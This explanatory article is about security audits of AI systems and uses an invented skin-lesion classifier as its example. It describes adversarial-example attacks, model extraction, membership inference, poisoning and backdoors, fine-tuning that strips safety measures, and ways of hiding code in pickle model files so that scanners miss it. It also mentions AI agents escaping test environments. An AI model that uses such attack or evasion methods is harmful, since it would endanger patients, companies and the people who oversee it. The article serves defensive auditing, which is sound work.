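# Security audits of AI systems: adversarial attacks, model extraction and privacy leaks

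## What a security audit of an AI system examines

A security audit of an AI system is an independent examination of how well the system withstands deliberate abuse, judged against requirements set beforehand. Much of the work is the same as for any other software, such as checking who can log in, where the company keeps its passwords and whether the server runs outdated code. The rest has no real counterpart in older software because it concerns the model, a large set of numbers that a computer worked out from examples and uses to produce answers. An attacker can exploit the model without breaking into anything, by building inputs that draw out wrong answers, copying the model by questioning it, or using its answers to learn about the data it was trained on.

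Suppose, for example, that a company sells a skin-lesion classifier built from several hospitals' records, which pair photographs of moles and other marks with biopsy results. For a small fee per photograph, a subscribing clinic can send in an image and get back a label, "benign" or "malignant", with a probability. *An explainable deep learning model classifies eight categories of pigmented skin lesions* (Iinuma, Fujii and colleagues, 2026) describes a real system of this kind for clinical photographs, validated on cases from several centres in Japan.

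### From hospital records to a paid service

The lesion classifier is a neural network. It turns the pixel values of a photograph into two scores through a long chain of multiplications and additions, with some simple non-linear steps in between. The numbers it multiplies by and adds are its weights. ResNet-50, a widely used image network, has about 25 million of them. Engineers choose the architecture, meaning the order and size of the operations, but the weights come from training.

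In training, a program runs a photograph through the network, compares the output with the biopsy result and computes a loss, a number that grows as the answer gets worse. The program then works out, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers it. With θ for the weights, x for the photograph, y for the correct label, L for the loss and η for a small step size, one update is

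θ ← θ − η · ∇θ L(θ, x, y)

where ∇θ L, the gradient, lists how the loss responds to each weight. The program repeats this over all the photographs, many times. At no stage does anyone tell it what a melanoma looks like.

The network outputs two scores, called logits. Ordinary code turns them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. If a photograph of a melanoma produces a logit of 2.0 for "malignant" and 0.5 for "benign", the exponentials are about 7.39 and 1.65, and the clinic sees "malignant, 82%". The formula does not guarantee that 82 out of 100 such lesions turn out to be cancer.

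A model needs other software to run it, so the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration's *Glossary of Terms* (2024) defines a model as one component of an AI system. The system around the lesion classifier's weights includes a data pipeline, which collects the hospital records and resizes the photographs to a standard size; a model file, which stores the weights; a server, which loads the file and does the arithmetic; and an interface, the address where a clinic's software sends photographs and receives answers. Each of these can have conventional security weaknesses. A stolen password may give an attacker access to the pipeline and the patient records in it, and a badly configured server may let a stranger download the model file.

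*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, March 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), provides the standard vocabulary for the less conventional weaknesses. It covers attacks that exploit the "statistical, data-based nature" of machine learning and leaves attacks on the surrounding platform to ordinary cybersecurity. An auditor has to examine both, because either kind of attack can expose a hospital's records.

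### Flaws in code that runs as written

Suppose the lesion classifier's server doesn't check whether a request comes from a paying subscriber, although someone intended it to. A reviewer can find the error in the code, a programmer can fix it, and a test can confirm the fix.

Suppose someone alters the melanoma photograph above too slightly for a dermatologist to notice, and the logits shift to 0.9 for "malignant" and 1.4 for "benign". The clinic then sees "benign, 62%". This answer is dangerously wrong, even though the server loaded the right file, multiplied the right numbers in the right order, and ran every line of code as its author intended.

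The central difficulty in auditing a trained network is that learned flaws appear even when the code runs exactly as written. A company may train a network to find cancers in photographs, but it has no specification that gives the correct output for every possible photograph. If anyone could write one, there would have been no need to train a network. Tools that search code for mistakes can't find these flaws, because they are in the weights and no document specifies what the weights should be.

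The difficulty also runs deeper than a shortage of good tools. Cavallaro and De Cristofaro (2023), in *Security and Privacy of AI*, point out that training a network and attacking it rest on the same calculation. Training holds the photograph fixed and moves the weights so that the loss falls. The attacker holds the weights fixed and moves the pixels so that the loss rises:

x ← x + η · ∇x L(θ, x, y)

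The gradient used to train the classifier also shows an attacker which pixels to change, and the company cannot remove it without giving up that training method.

Fixing a flaw in a model also differs from fixing one in ordinary code. The company has to retrain the model or put filters around it, then measure whether the problem has lessened, because there is no line of code to patch. Vassilev and colleagues contrast this with modern cryptography, where designers can often prove that a method is secure under stated conditions. No comparable proofs exist for the learning algorithms in wide use, and engineers have adopted most defences because they seem to work. An auditor's evidence about the learned part of a system therefore consists mostly of measurements of how often an attack of a given strength succeeds, and over how many attempts.

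### The three targets

An audit examines whether the model still answers correctly under attack. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make the model give a wrong or harmful answer. Vassilev and colleagues call this attack "evasion" and class it as a violation of integrity. The alteration need not be subtle or mathematical. They cite an investigation of a commercial detector of phishing pages, which are fake login screens used to steal passwords. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the investigators found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by cropping, masking and blurring images.

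Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) argued in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* that the motive for fooling a medical classifier would be money. They expected insurers to require an algorithm's confirmation of a diagnosis before paying for treatment. A clinic that wanted to bill for removing harmless moles could then alter its photographs until the lesion classifier called them malignant. Sending in a picture of somebody else's melanoma would be simpler but easier to catch, because skin photographs are often distinctive enough to identify a patient and the insurer could compare each with earlier pictures of the same person. An altered photograph still shows the right patient. The insurance scenario was a forecast, but Finlayson and colleagues also tested attacks on classifiers they had trained to detect melanoma, collapsed lungs on chest X-rays and eye damage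 from diabetes. They fooled all three, both with and without access to the weights.

Newer medical systems that accept text as well as images are also open to a cruder attack. *AI in Dermato-Oncology*, a 2026 study, reports a test of three such vision-language models on 52 skin lesions with confirmed diagnoses. The models initially got 58 to 62% right. One adversarial word, placed on the image or in the file's metadata, brought accuracy close to zero, while their reported confidence did not fall. The sample is small, but the drop is far too large for chance to explain. The invented classifier does not read text, so this attack would not carry over to it directly, but a clinic that replaced it with a general-purpose model would take on the weakness.

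**The secrecy of the model.** Model extraction means using a model's answers to copy all or part of it. It differs from weight theft, in which someone takes the model file itself, and which ordinary security measures are meant to prevent. To extract the lesion classifier, a competitor would open an account, submit photographs, and train a new network on the returned labels, using the interface only in ways it allows.

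In *Assessing Risk of Stealing Proprietary Models for Medical Imaging Tasks*, Raj, Swaika and colleagues (2025) tested model extraction on a published research model that detects gallbladder cancer in ultrasound images, using it as a stand-in for a commercial one. They sent it 5,000 images from a public collection, received only the top label for each, and trained several copies. The best copy was right 77% of the time, against 90% for the original. Two radiologists whose results they list for comparison scored 70% and 68%, so a copy can be noticeably worse than the original and still be worth selling.

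Model extraction can do more damage than lost income. Vassilev and colleagues observe that it is often a step towards another attack. Someone who has a copy of the model can compute gradients on it at leisure, alter photographs to fool it, and then try them on the original, where many may also work.

A security audit examines whether the training data stays secret. In membership inference, an attacker uses a model's behaviour to decide whether a given record was in its training data. For example, an attacker who has a photograph of someone's mole might submit it to the lesion classifier and judge from the answer whether the classifier was trained on it. If so, the attacker would learn that the person had been a patient at one of the hospitals and had a biopsy, though nothing new about the mole itself. Vassilev and colleagues give the similar case of a study of people with a rare disease,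 where knowing that someone took part reveals their diagnosis.

Memorisation occurs when a model stores particular training data in a way that lets someone extract it. Language models can repeat passages of their training text when prompted in the right way. The lesion classifier returns a label and a percentage, so nobody can ask it for a photograph, but this protection depends partly on the weights staying secret. Vassilev and colleagues describe research that reconstructed training data from the weights of a neural network with two output classes, the kind of network the invented company sells. A stolen model file could therefore expose patient data.

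NIST's taxonomy groups extraction, membership inference and memorisation under "privacy", then separates attacks on the privacy of the model from attacks on the privacy of the data. The term can mislead, because conventional security would use "confidentiality" for both. The distinction between model and data matters because the attacks harm different people. Extracting the lesion classifier harms the company, while identifying a training record harms a patient who may never have heard of the company and has no say in what it and its auditor agree to test.

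Attackers can also interfere with training by poisoning the model, which means tampering with its training data or weights. A backdoor is a type of poisoning that makes the model misbehave only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose.

### Audits, red teams and penetration tests

People use these three terms loosely, although their definitions are fairly clear. Bogen (2025), in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, warns that vague terms let "checkbox compliance" pass for scrutiny. ISO (2026), the international standards body, describes an audit in its guidelines for auditing management systems as a systematic, independent and documented process of collecting objective evidence and determining how far it satisfies the audit criteria. The criteria are requirements that may come from a law, a contract, an industry standard or the organisation's own policies. A finding is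 the result of comparing the evidence with the criteria, and it indicates conformity or nonconformity.

Red teaming has a different purpose from an audit. NTIA defines it as a structured effort to find flaws in an AI system, often in cooperation with the developer. A penetration test is narrower and older. In one of the definitions collected in NIST's *Penetration Testing*, evaluators imitate real attacks to find ways around the security features of an application, system or network, usually looking for combinations of weaknesses that give more access than any single weakness.

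Suppose a red team spends two weeks on the lesion classifier and finds forty photographs that fool it. This proves that the weakness exists, but not how common it is or whether the classifier falls short of anything the company promised. If the team found nothing, a hospital would know even less, because the classifier might be robust or the team might have missed its weaknesses. An auditor can use either result, but has to add a criterion (for instance, that a specified attacker can make the classifier label no more than 5% of malignant photographs as benign), a record of everything the testers tried, and a judgement of whether the classifier meets the criterion.

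An organisation also risks hiring the wrong red team. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, objects that "red-teaming" has narrowed to mean typing prompts into chatbots, which leaves out every system that is not a language model, including the lesion classifier.

The sources disagree somewhat about how independent an auditor must be. ISO accepts first-party audits, which an organisation conducts on itself, second-party audits by customers, and third-party audits by outside bodies. The vocabulary behind that standard, as ERA's *Audit* reproduces it for the European railways, requires only that auditors not be responsible for what they examine. NTIA acknowledges that companies examine their own systems but reserves the word "audit" for independent evaluations. The stricter usage is safer for the hospitals that supplied the records.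 Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe the conflict of interest a developer faces when it competes on speed and market position while also deciding whether its own precautions are sufficient.

Outsiders may have no stake in the result, but they often lack the access they need to reach one. Bogen finds the same trade-off between access and credibility across the hundreds of assessment methods that her team sorted. Brundage and colleagues therefore define an audit of a leading AI developer as work done by a third party with deep and secure access to information that the company does not publish. Their proposal goes well beyond testing a single product and covers the whole company, including its governance and hardware.

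Even a careful audit establishes less than its readers tend to assume. Financial auditors have long faced what Brundage and colleagues call the expectations gap, the difference between what the public believes an audit guarantees and the more limited job the auditor agreed to do. A hospital that hears that the lesion classifier "passed a security audit" may conclude that patient data cannot leak, but the auditor tried only certain attacks, with a certain budget, on one version of the weights. If the company retrains the model next month with another hospital's records, the weights will change, and the audit's results will be measurements of a version it no longer sells.

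## Setting the scope: attackers, access and pass criteria

Audit results apply only to the version of the weights and the set of attacks tested, so the company and its auditor have to agree on both in writing before testing starts. The central document is the threat model, which describes the attacker's goals, knowledge, capabilities and resources. A classifier that withstands an attacker with 100 queries may fail against one with 10,000, so a success rate means little without a description of the attacker.

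Vassilev and colleagues provide terms for describing attackers' knowledge and capabilities. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and architecture. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing beyond what an ordinary user sees. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge and might, for example, know the architecture but not the weights. Capabilities range from controlling the training data, the model or the source code to only being able to send queries.

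A clinic that subscribes to the lesion classifier can query the service with photographs it chooses. A technician at one of the hospitals could also slip altered records into the training data. If the audit doesn't cover the technician's attack, the scope document should list that exclusion, or a hospital may assume that the auditor tested for data poisoning.

### A threat model for each attack

The figures in this table are invented, and assume that the company charges €0.50 per photograph.

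| | Fooling the classifier | Copying the classifier | Identifying a patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Goal** | A clinic wants harmless moles to come back "malignant" so that an insurer pays to remove them | A competitor wants a classifier good enough to sell | An employer wants to know whether a job applicant had a biopsy at one of the hospitals |
| **Knowledge** | The label and percentage for each photograph; the general type of network | The same, plus public collections of skin photographs | The same, plus the exact photograph in the hospital's record |
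| **Capabilities** | Change any pixel by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255; submit photographs | Open several accounts; train a network on the answers | Submit the photograph and altered versions of it |
| **Budget** | 600 queries per photograph | 20,000 queries, costing €10,000 | 100 queries per person |
| **Pass criterion** | The attack turns at most 5% of benign photographs "malignant" | The best copy is at least 15 percentage points less accurate than the original | When the attack wrongly flags 1% of non-patients, it flags at most 2% of actual patients |

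The clinic wants to profit, which limits how many queries it will make. If an insurer pays €300 for removing a mole, a clinic that makes more than 600 queries on one photograph loses money. That limit is too low for a clinic that prepares its alterations on a copy of the model, where queries cost almost nothing, so the auditor should test that attack too.

The attacker's goal also determines which mistakes count. The criterion suggested earlier, that an attacker should be able to get no more than 5% of malignant photographs classified as "benign", protects patients from missed cancers. The fraudulent clinic wants benign photographs classified as malignant. A classifier could resist one attack while failing badly against the other, so an auditor who cares about both needs a separate test for each.

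The criterion for copying is harder to justify because the required accuracy gap between the original and the copy rests on a guess about what customers would buy. Raj and colleagues trained a copy of a gallbladder classifier that was 13 points less accurate than the original but still scored higher than either radiologist. The original would pass if the required gap were ten points, but would fail with the 15 points in the table.

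In the table, the employer attempting the privacy attack has the exact photograph from the hospital's record. Few employers could get it, but assuming they can is the more cautious choice for patients. If the attack fails even with that photograph, it will probably also fail for someone with a different picture of the same mole.

For the bottom row, the NIST report by Vassilev and colleagues does not recommend an acceptable level of risk, on the grounds that this depends too heavily on the use.

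### What each level of access lets an auditor test

An auditor doesn't have to work under the attacker's restrictions. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that white-box attacks assume an unusually well-informed attacker, but say the main reason to study them is to see how a system holds up in the worst case.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) sets out which tests become possible at each level of access. With outputs only, an auditor can measure accuracy on a set of photographs, alter images by hand or by automated trial and error, and build adversarial examples on a different model in the hope that they also fool the audited one. The auditor can also carry out the copying attack in full, because the competitor in the table has access only to outputs too.

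Access to the logits adds precision. For a classifier with two answers, the probability *p* of "malignant" and the two logits are related by

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = logit for "malignant" − logit for "benign"

so the percentage already reveals the difference between the logits, apart from rounding. The melanoma photograph described earlier had a difference of 1.5, and a clinic would see "82%" for anything between about 1.48 and 1.55. An attacker who changes a few pixels and shifts the difference by 0.01 will usually see no change, and can't tell whether the alteration helped. An auditor with the logits can.

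With the weights, the auditor can calculate the gradient directly instead of estimating it from thousands of queries. The auditor can also run latent-space attacks, which alter the numbers inside the network rather than the photograph, and do interpretability work, which studies what those numbers represent. If the system is a language model, the auditor can fine-tune it, which means giving it a short further round of training, and check whether its safety measures survive. An auditor who can only type prompts cannot run this test. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety measures.

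Training data and documents are a separate kind of access, which Casper and colleagues call "outside-the-box". An auditor who has the model file but no list of the patient photographs it was trained on can guess which patients were included, as an attacker would, but can't check how many guesses were right. Source code, training settings and the company's own test results help the auditor trace a weakness to its cause and focus on what the company hasn't tried.

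### How much access is enough

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access cannot support a rigorous audit, mainly because a search that finds no failures proves little. There are too many possible inputs, such as photographs, to try them all, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter and tends to miss backdoors and other rare failures. Without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can rule out a failure. Many black-box attacks are also slower versions of white-box ones, because they use repeated queries to approximate a gradient that an auditor with the weights could compute exactly. Casper and colleagues therefore recommend white-box audits even for a service that shows its customers only the outputs.

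A black-box audit can mislead as well. If the company puts a filter in front of the lesion classifier to reject suspicious photographs, the auditor sees only the combined result and can't tell whether the network itself is robust. A company that knows the test photographs in advance could also adjust the classifier's answers to them without fixing the underlying weakness.

Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that an auditor can conclude little from the training data, training procedure or architecture without the trained model, because the same data or procedure can produce models that behave very differently. Only the trained model provides evidence about the product the company sells. Querying it exposes fewer secrets than inspecting its internals, takes fewer resources, and works unchanged if the company switches to a new architecture. Cen and Alur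 therefore treat black-box access as the minimum every auditor should have, but they say it will not always be sufficient. For example, it can't show what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. They differ on how much access auditors should have by default. Casper and colleagues want deeper access whenever an audit claims to be thorough, while Cen and Alur would add access when a particular test requires it. Cen and Alur also think access to the whole training process is often unnecessary, because a standardised audit can't be tailored to every system.

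For the lesion classifier, the access an auditor needs depends on the attack. The copying test needs only outputs, while the patient test needs the list of training photographs. Casper and colleagues' argument is strongest for adversarial examples, because an auditor who searches without the gradient and finds none can't tell whether the classifier is robust or the search was poor.

Cen and Alur also go too far when they say black-box results are guaranteed to reflect the system's behaviour in practice. That is true only if the company connects the auditor to the model it sells, and they list protection against a company substituting a different model as future work.

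### Protecting the company's secrets

Companies fear that an auditor with deeper access will leak the weights or trade secrets to a competitor, or let a dangerous model reach people who would misuse it. Cen and Alur say the training procedure is arguably the most valuable secret. The lesion company must also protect patient records.

Casper and colleagues propose technical, physical and legal safeguards. The company can keep the weights on its own server and let the auditor send programs to run there, an arrangement they call de facto white-box access. The auditor might develop these programs on a mock model with mock data before submitting them.

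An auditor may be able to reconstruct a model's weights even if the weight file stays on the server. Each layer of a network multiplies its inputs, *a*, by a table of weights, *W*, to produce *z* = *Wa*. If the server returns both *a* and *z* for enough different photographs, the auditor can find *W* by solving a system of linear equations. The final layer of a ResNet-50 takes 2,048 inputs, so a little over 2,000 suitable photographs would be enough to recover that layer's weights. Casper and colleagues warn of this kind of reconstruction and suggest letting the company object to particular requests and have someone adjudicate.

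Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors with unrestricted access work in a secure room at the company, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear sites. Contracts can add confidentiality clauses and rules against conflicts of interest, as in financial auditing. They think these measures could make auditors no more likely to leak information than employees, whom competitors regularly try to recruit. This is plausible, but it rests on analogies with other industries, not on any record of leaks from AI audits.

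### Who has to prove what

A pass criterion also needs a rule for unclear results. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the auditor starts from a presumption and abandons it only if the evidence is strong enough. They write *g(f)* for the amount by which a model *f* exceeds the permitted limit, so the model complies when *g(f)* ≤ 0. For the fraudulent clinic, *g(f)* = *r* − 0.05, where *r* is the true share of benign photographs that the attack causes the model to label "malignant".

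Suppose the auditor attacks 200 benign photographs and succeeds with six, or 3%. If the audit presumes compliance, the classifier passes, because this result doesn't suggest that *r* is above 5%. If the audit presumes non-compliance, the company has to show that *r* is below 5%, and six successes are too many. A classifier with a true rate of exactly 5% would produce six or fewer about 12% of the time, and auditors who follow the usual statistical convention want that probability to be below 5%. The classifier would have passed with four successes.

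The presumption also affects how much the company wants to disclose. The company benefits from handing over as little as possible if the auditor has to prove a violation, but has a reason to supply more evidence if it has to prove compliance itself. Cen and Alur criticise New York City's law on bias audits of hiring software for demanding "statistically significant" results without specifying the presumption. A statistical test can only reject its presumption, so an audit that presumes compliance can never produce statistically significant evidence of compliance, however much data the employer provides.

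Presuming non-compliance seems better for a cancer classifier, although it requires more test photographs. Under either presumption, the calculation covers only the attack the auditor tried, and a stronger attack would have a higher *r*.

### What law and standards ask

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring tests like these. *Article 15*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It lists poisoning, adversarial examples and confidentiality attacks among the problems companies must address where appropriate, but sets no numerical thresholds for them. Companies must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, and the Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks.

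Article 15 covers ordinary faults and deliberate attacks in separate paragraphs. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) similarly distinguishes adversarial changes to a model's inputs from natural ones. Good results on photographs that are blurred or come from an unfamiliar camera are therefore weak evidence that the lesion classifier meets the requirement on attacks.

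The lesion classifier would almost certainly count as high-risk. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains that the category includes medical software that needs an outside assessment under EU device law, as most diagnostic AI does. The European Parliament and Council postponed the obligations for high-risk systems in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), partly because the supporting technical standards were late. As of December 2026, Article 15 is due to apply to medical devices and other regulated products from 2 August 2028, and to the Act's separate list of high-risk uses from 2 December 2027. A product already on the market by the relevant date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly.

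The Commission's powers over general-purpose models have been in force since 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92* page. They don't cover the lesion classifier, but they would cover a general-purpose model that a clinic used in its place. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the Commission may evaluate such a model to investigate systemic risks, or to check compliance when the information it has gathered is insufficient, and a company that refuses access faces fines.

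*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Commission to request access to source code, weights and the hosting infrastructure, as well as the ability to change the system's internal state during a test. The Commission may request every level of access that the company's own employees have, and more. It may also order the company to switch off logs of the Commission's tests, which makes it harder for the company to learn the tests and prepare for them. When the Commission appoints outside experts, it has to consider their contracts with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. These provisions don't define what result would count as a pass.

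Data protection law already applies to the hospital records. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates Europe's national privacy regulators, explains when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model must be "insignificant", and so must the likelihood that queries could produce such data, intentionally or not. Regulators judge each case separately and must consider all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use. Mondaq's *Unwrapping the EDPB's Guidance on AI Models and Data Protection* takes the extraction test to include membership inference, so the last column of the table above is directly relevant to the lesion classifier's legal status.

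The EDPB accepts evidence of resistance to state-of-the-art attacks but does not define "insignificant" as a percentage. If operating a model involves no personal data, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation does not apply to its operation. If the model still contains personal data, regulators will ask whether a hospital that runs it checked appropriately that the developer had trained it lawfully.

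The EDPB's newer *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) are a draft, and the public could comment on them until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). Under the draft, data that meets three criteria counts as anonymous, and data that fails any of them needs further analysis. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) notes that the same dataset can be personal data for one holder and anonymous for another, depending on what each can realistically do with it. If regulators apply this reasoning to models, they will need something very like a threat model, because weights that reveal nothing to a clinic might identify patients to a hospital that still has the original photographs.

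Technical standards give an auditor more to check but don't set the main pass thresholds. ETSI EN 304 223, a European standard completed in December 2025, sets baseline security requirements for AI systems from design to retirement. It calls for testing but doesn't specify an acceptable attack success rate. ISO/IEC 27090, which offers guidance on security threats to AI, was at the draft stage in 2025, so an auditor should check its current edition before citing it. The OWASP AI Testing Guide, which a volunteer security community released in November 2025, describes individual tests, including ones for adversarial examples and membership inference. Any pass mark taken from it binds a company only if the audit contract adopts it. In June 2025, the French privacy regulator CNIL and its partners announced PANAME, an 18-month project to build software for testing whether models leak personal data.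 A regulator still has to decide how much leakage is acceptable.

### Rules of engagement

An auditor needs written permission to copy a model or try to identify patients, because doing so without permission could be a crime. The permission should name the accounts, dates and methods it covers, and someone at the company who can halt the work. The company can't always give this permission alone, since a cloud provider may own the server and contracts with hospitals may limit who can see their records.

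Testing on a separate copy of the service protects the clinics that depend on the live one. Vassilev and colleagues describe energy-latency attacks, which need only black-box access and can disrupt a service for its other users. An auditor who tried one on the live lesion classifier could delay diagnoses.

A successful privacy test causes some of the harm it measures, because the auditor learns that a real person had a biopsy. Using code numbers instead of names reduces this harm, because the auditor needs to know whether photograph 4,112 was in the training data, not whose mole it shows. The agreement should keep any recovered records on the company's own systems, say who may see them, and set a date for deleting them. The auditor should also delete the copied classifier, because a copy accurate enough to make the company's system fail the audit may also be accurate enough to sell.

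AI agents, which can take actions such as running commands or sending email, need stricter containment. The lesion classifier can only return a wrong label, but an agent under attack might delete files or contact strangers. Auditors should give the agent fake accounts and passwords that open nothing real, block every network connection the test doesn't need, and store the logs where the agent can't alter them. These barriers may have gaps, so auditors should try to break out of the test environment before putting an agent in it. They should also agree in advance whom to warn if the agent escapes.

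## Reviewing the code and the model file

Once auditors have permission, they usually begin with the parts of the system that people wrote. A flaw there can make much of the remaining work pointless, since a competitor who can download the lesion classifier's model file has no reason to spend €10,000 on queries to copy the model. Auditors also have mature tools for reviewing these parts.

### Reading code and running it

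Static analysis examines code without running it. In one common form, a tool marks every value that comes from a user as untrusted, follows it through the program, and warns if it reaches a sensitive operation, such as opening a file or running a command, without passing a check.

*Practical Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, a set of notes by Anley from the security company NCC Group, describes a server that lets users choose a version of the model. The server finds the file by joining a folder name to whatever the user typed. The programmer expects something like "classifier_v2", but an attacker can type the symbols for "go up one folder" several times, followed by the location of a file uploaded earlier, and the server will load that file as its model. A static analyser can find this flaw because it can trace the user's input all the way to the line that opens the file. The programmer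 can fix it by accepting only names from a fixed list.

Missing checks are harder to find automatically. ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* describes such a flaw in LiteLLM, a widely used program that passes requests from applications to language models. Anyone with an account, even a read-only one, could reach the administrative functions. A tool can't detect a missing check unless somebody has specified who should have access, so a human reviewer has to compare the code with the permissions the company intended. If the system is a language-model agent, the reviewer also lists the actions the code lets the model take.

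Dynamic analysis means running the program and observing its behavior. In fuzzing, a widely used form, a tool feeds the program huge numbers of odd inputs and records any crash. For the lesion classifier's server, these might include photographs that are cut off halfway or have a listed width of zero pixels. A coverage-guided fuzzer also records which lines of code each input runs. It keeps the inputs that reach new lines and alters them further, so its tests gradually reach deeper into the program.

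An audit needs both static analysis and tests that run the program. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a bug that appears only when the input equals one particular 32-bit number. Random inputs would trigger it about once in 4.3 billion tries, but a static analyser can find the comparison in the code. Static tools also often warn about paths that can never occur, and running the program is the easiest way to check those warnings.

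An audit of PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, combined the two. The PHP Foundation, which supports the language's development, commissioned the French security company Quarkslab to do the audit in 2024. According to PHP Architect's *PHP Security in 2025* (2025), Quarkslab had two months to review hundreds of thousands of lines of code, so it concentrated on the components that handle outside data or passwords and built new fuzzers for them. heise online's *PHP security check uncovers critical vulnerabilities* lists 27 findings, 17 of them related to security and two of high severity. One flaw, in the code that connects PHP to databases, could expose data from earlier queries.

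### Leaked keys and borrowed code

Programs use secret keys to log in to other services, and programmers sometimes leave these keys in the code. For example, an engineer's script for downloading hospital records might contain a key to the lesion company's storage. The auditor searches both the current code and older versions for these keys, because version-control software keeps deleted files in its history.

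A leaked key works until it is cancelled, even if the file containing it is deleted. In May 2026, LiteLLM's developers accidentally published a file containing a master key, then removed the file without cancelling the key. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that an attacker used the key in October to take control of the project's code and release a version that stole passwords. Users downloaded that version about 49,000 times in roughly two hours. *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (Help Net Security, 2026) explains that the malicious code ran even if the user's application never loaded LiteLLM, because it was in files that Python runs whenever it starts.

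The attack also shows the limits of checking dependencies, the outside packages that a program relies on. An auditor normally lists every package and version and compares the list with public databases of known vulnerabilities, but no database would have included a release that was an hour old. Digital signatures would not have helped either, because the attacker had taken over the process that built and signed the packages, as IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* reports. A company that had pinned its dependencies, installing only exact versions it had already checked, would have avoided the poisoned release.

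Some borrowed software is unsafe in its default settings. Anley quotes a warning in the documentation for TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, that its server for training across several computers accepts connections from anywhere and runs what it receives without checks. Engineers often assume the server is on an isolated network. An auditor of the lesion classifier should check that it is, because an intruder there could reach both the weights and the patient records.

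### Model files that can run code

A model file may contain instructions as well as the numbers that make up the weights. Many Python libraries save models in the pickle format, which records the steps for rebuilding an object. When a program loads the file, Python carries out these steps in order. One step can import a function by name, and a later step can call it with values stored in the file. Legitimate files use these steps to rebuild the model's layers. An attacker can use them to run operating-system commands while the file is loading, before the model is used.

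The lesion company could easily come across such a file, because engineers often download a network that someone else trained on ordinary photographs and retrain it on their own images. A malicious download would run on the computer that holds the hospital records. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 10,023 popular model repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, and found pickle files in 9.3% of them. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) notes that people have already found many malicious repositories there. Hugging Face scans pickle files against lists of allowed and forbidden functions, but no such list can be complete.

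Attackers can get around a scanner by exploiting differences between how the scanner and the model's own library read a file. If they pack the instructions in an unusual way, the scanner may fail to find them even though the library unpacks and runs them. Qin and colleagues tried three scanners on seven examples from earlier research, and none of the scanners could process any of them. An attacker can also disguise which function the file will call by first changing a table that Python uses to look up functions. Qin and colleagues built two attacks of this type, and one scanner, ModelScan, processed both files and reported nothing wrong.

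Scanners also raise many false alarms. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, flagged 177 of 697 harmless files, and a stricter scanner called Fickling flagged nearly all the harmless files it could process. Qin and colleagues inspected the 21 files in the sample that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe" by hand and found that all were harmless. Most were image-recognition models that needed a function attackers also use, and a scanner that flags files by function name can't distinguish the two uses.

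Qin and colleagues propose DITTO, a scanner that opens the file the way the model's library would, simulates the risky steps without executing them, and uses a language model to check whether those steps fit the job of rebuilding a network. It caught all 92 malicious files in a test set and wrongly flagged an average of 0.7% of the 959 harmless ones. That is a large improvement, though most of the attacks were of types already in the research literature. An adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of DITTO, would be a harder test, especially because the language model has to read text that the attacker wrote.

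A company can also use a restricted loader, which runs only the functions on a short approved list. Some harmless models won't load as a result. Qin and colleagues cite an evaluation in which one such loader, PickleBall, rejected 51 of 252 harmless models.

Formats such as Safetensors and GGUF avoid the problem by storing only data, such as the names and sizes of the layers and the numbers in them, with no way to include a function call. Avoiding pickle is not enough, since Anley shows that models saved by the Keras library in the HDF5 format could include a layer made of arbitrary code. The auditor should also fuzz the program that reads the file, to find bugs that a malformed file might exploit.

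If the lesion company converted its model from pickle to Safetensors, loading the file would no longer run hidden instructions. But the conversion would preserve every weight, so any backdoor trained into the network would remain.

### Tying the audit to one set of weights

An auditor can identify the exact file under test with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 64-character hash for a file of any size. Changing a single weight gives a completely different hash, and nobody has published a practical way to construct two files with the same one. The auditor computes the hash before testing and prints it in the report. Retraining changes the hash, so a hospital using the model can compare hashes to tell when the report covers an older version.

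The hash identifies the file rather than the model's behaviour. Converting the classifier to Safetensors would change the hash even if the weights stayed the same, so the company should convert it before the audit. The classifier's answers can also change while the hash stays the same, for instance if a programmer alters the code that shrinks photographs to the standard size, so the auditor should also record hashes of the surrounding code and its dependencies.

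A clinic that uses the paid interface can't check any of this because it never receives the model file. Someone with access to the server has to confirm that the server loads the file the auditor tested.

### AI as a code reviewer

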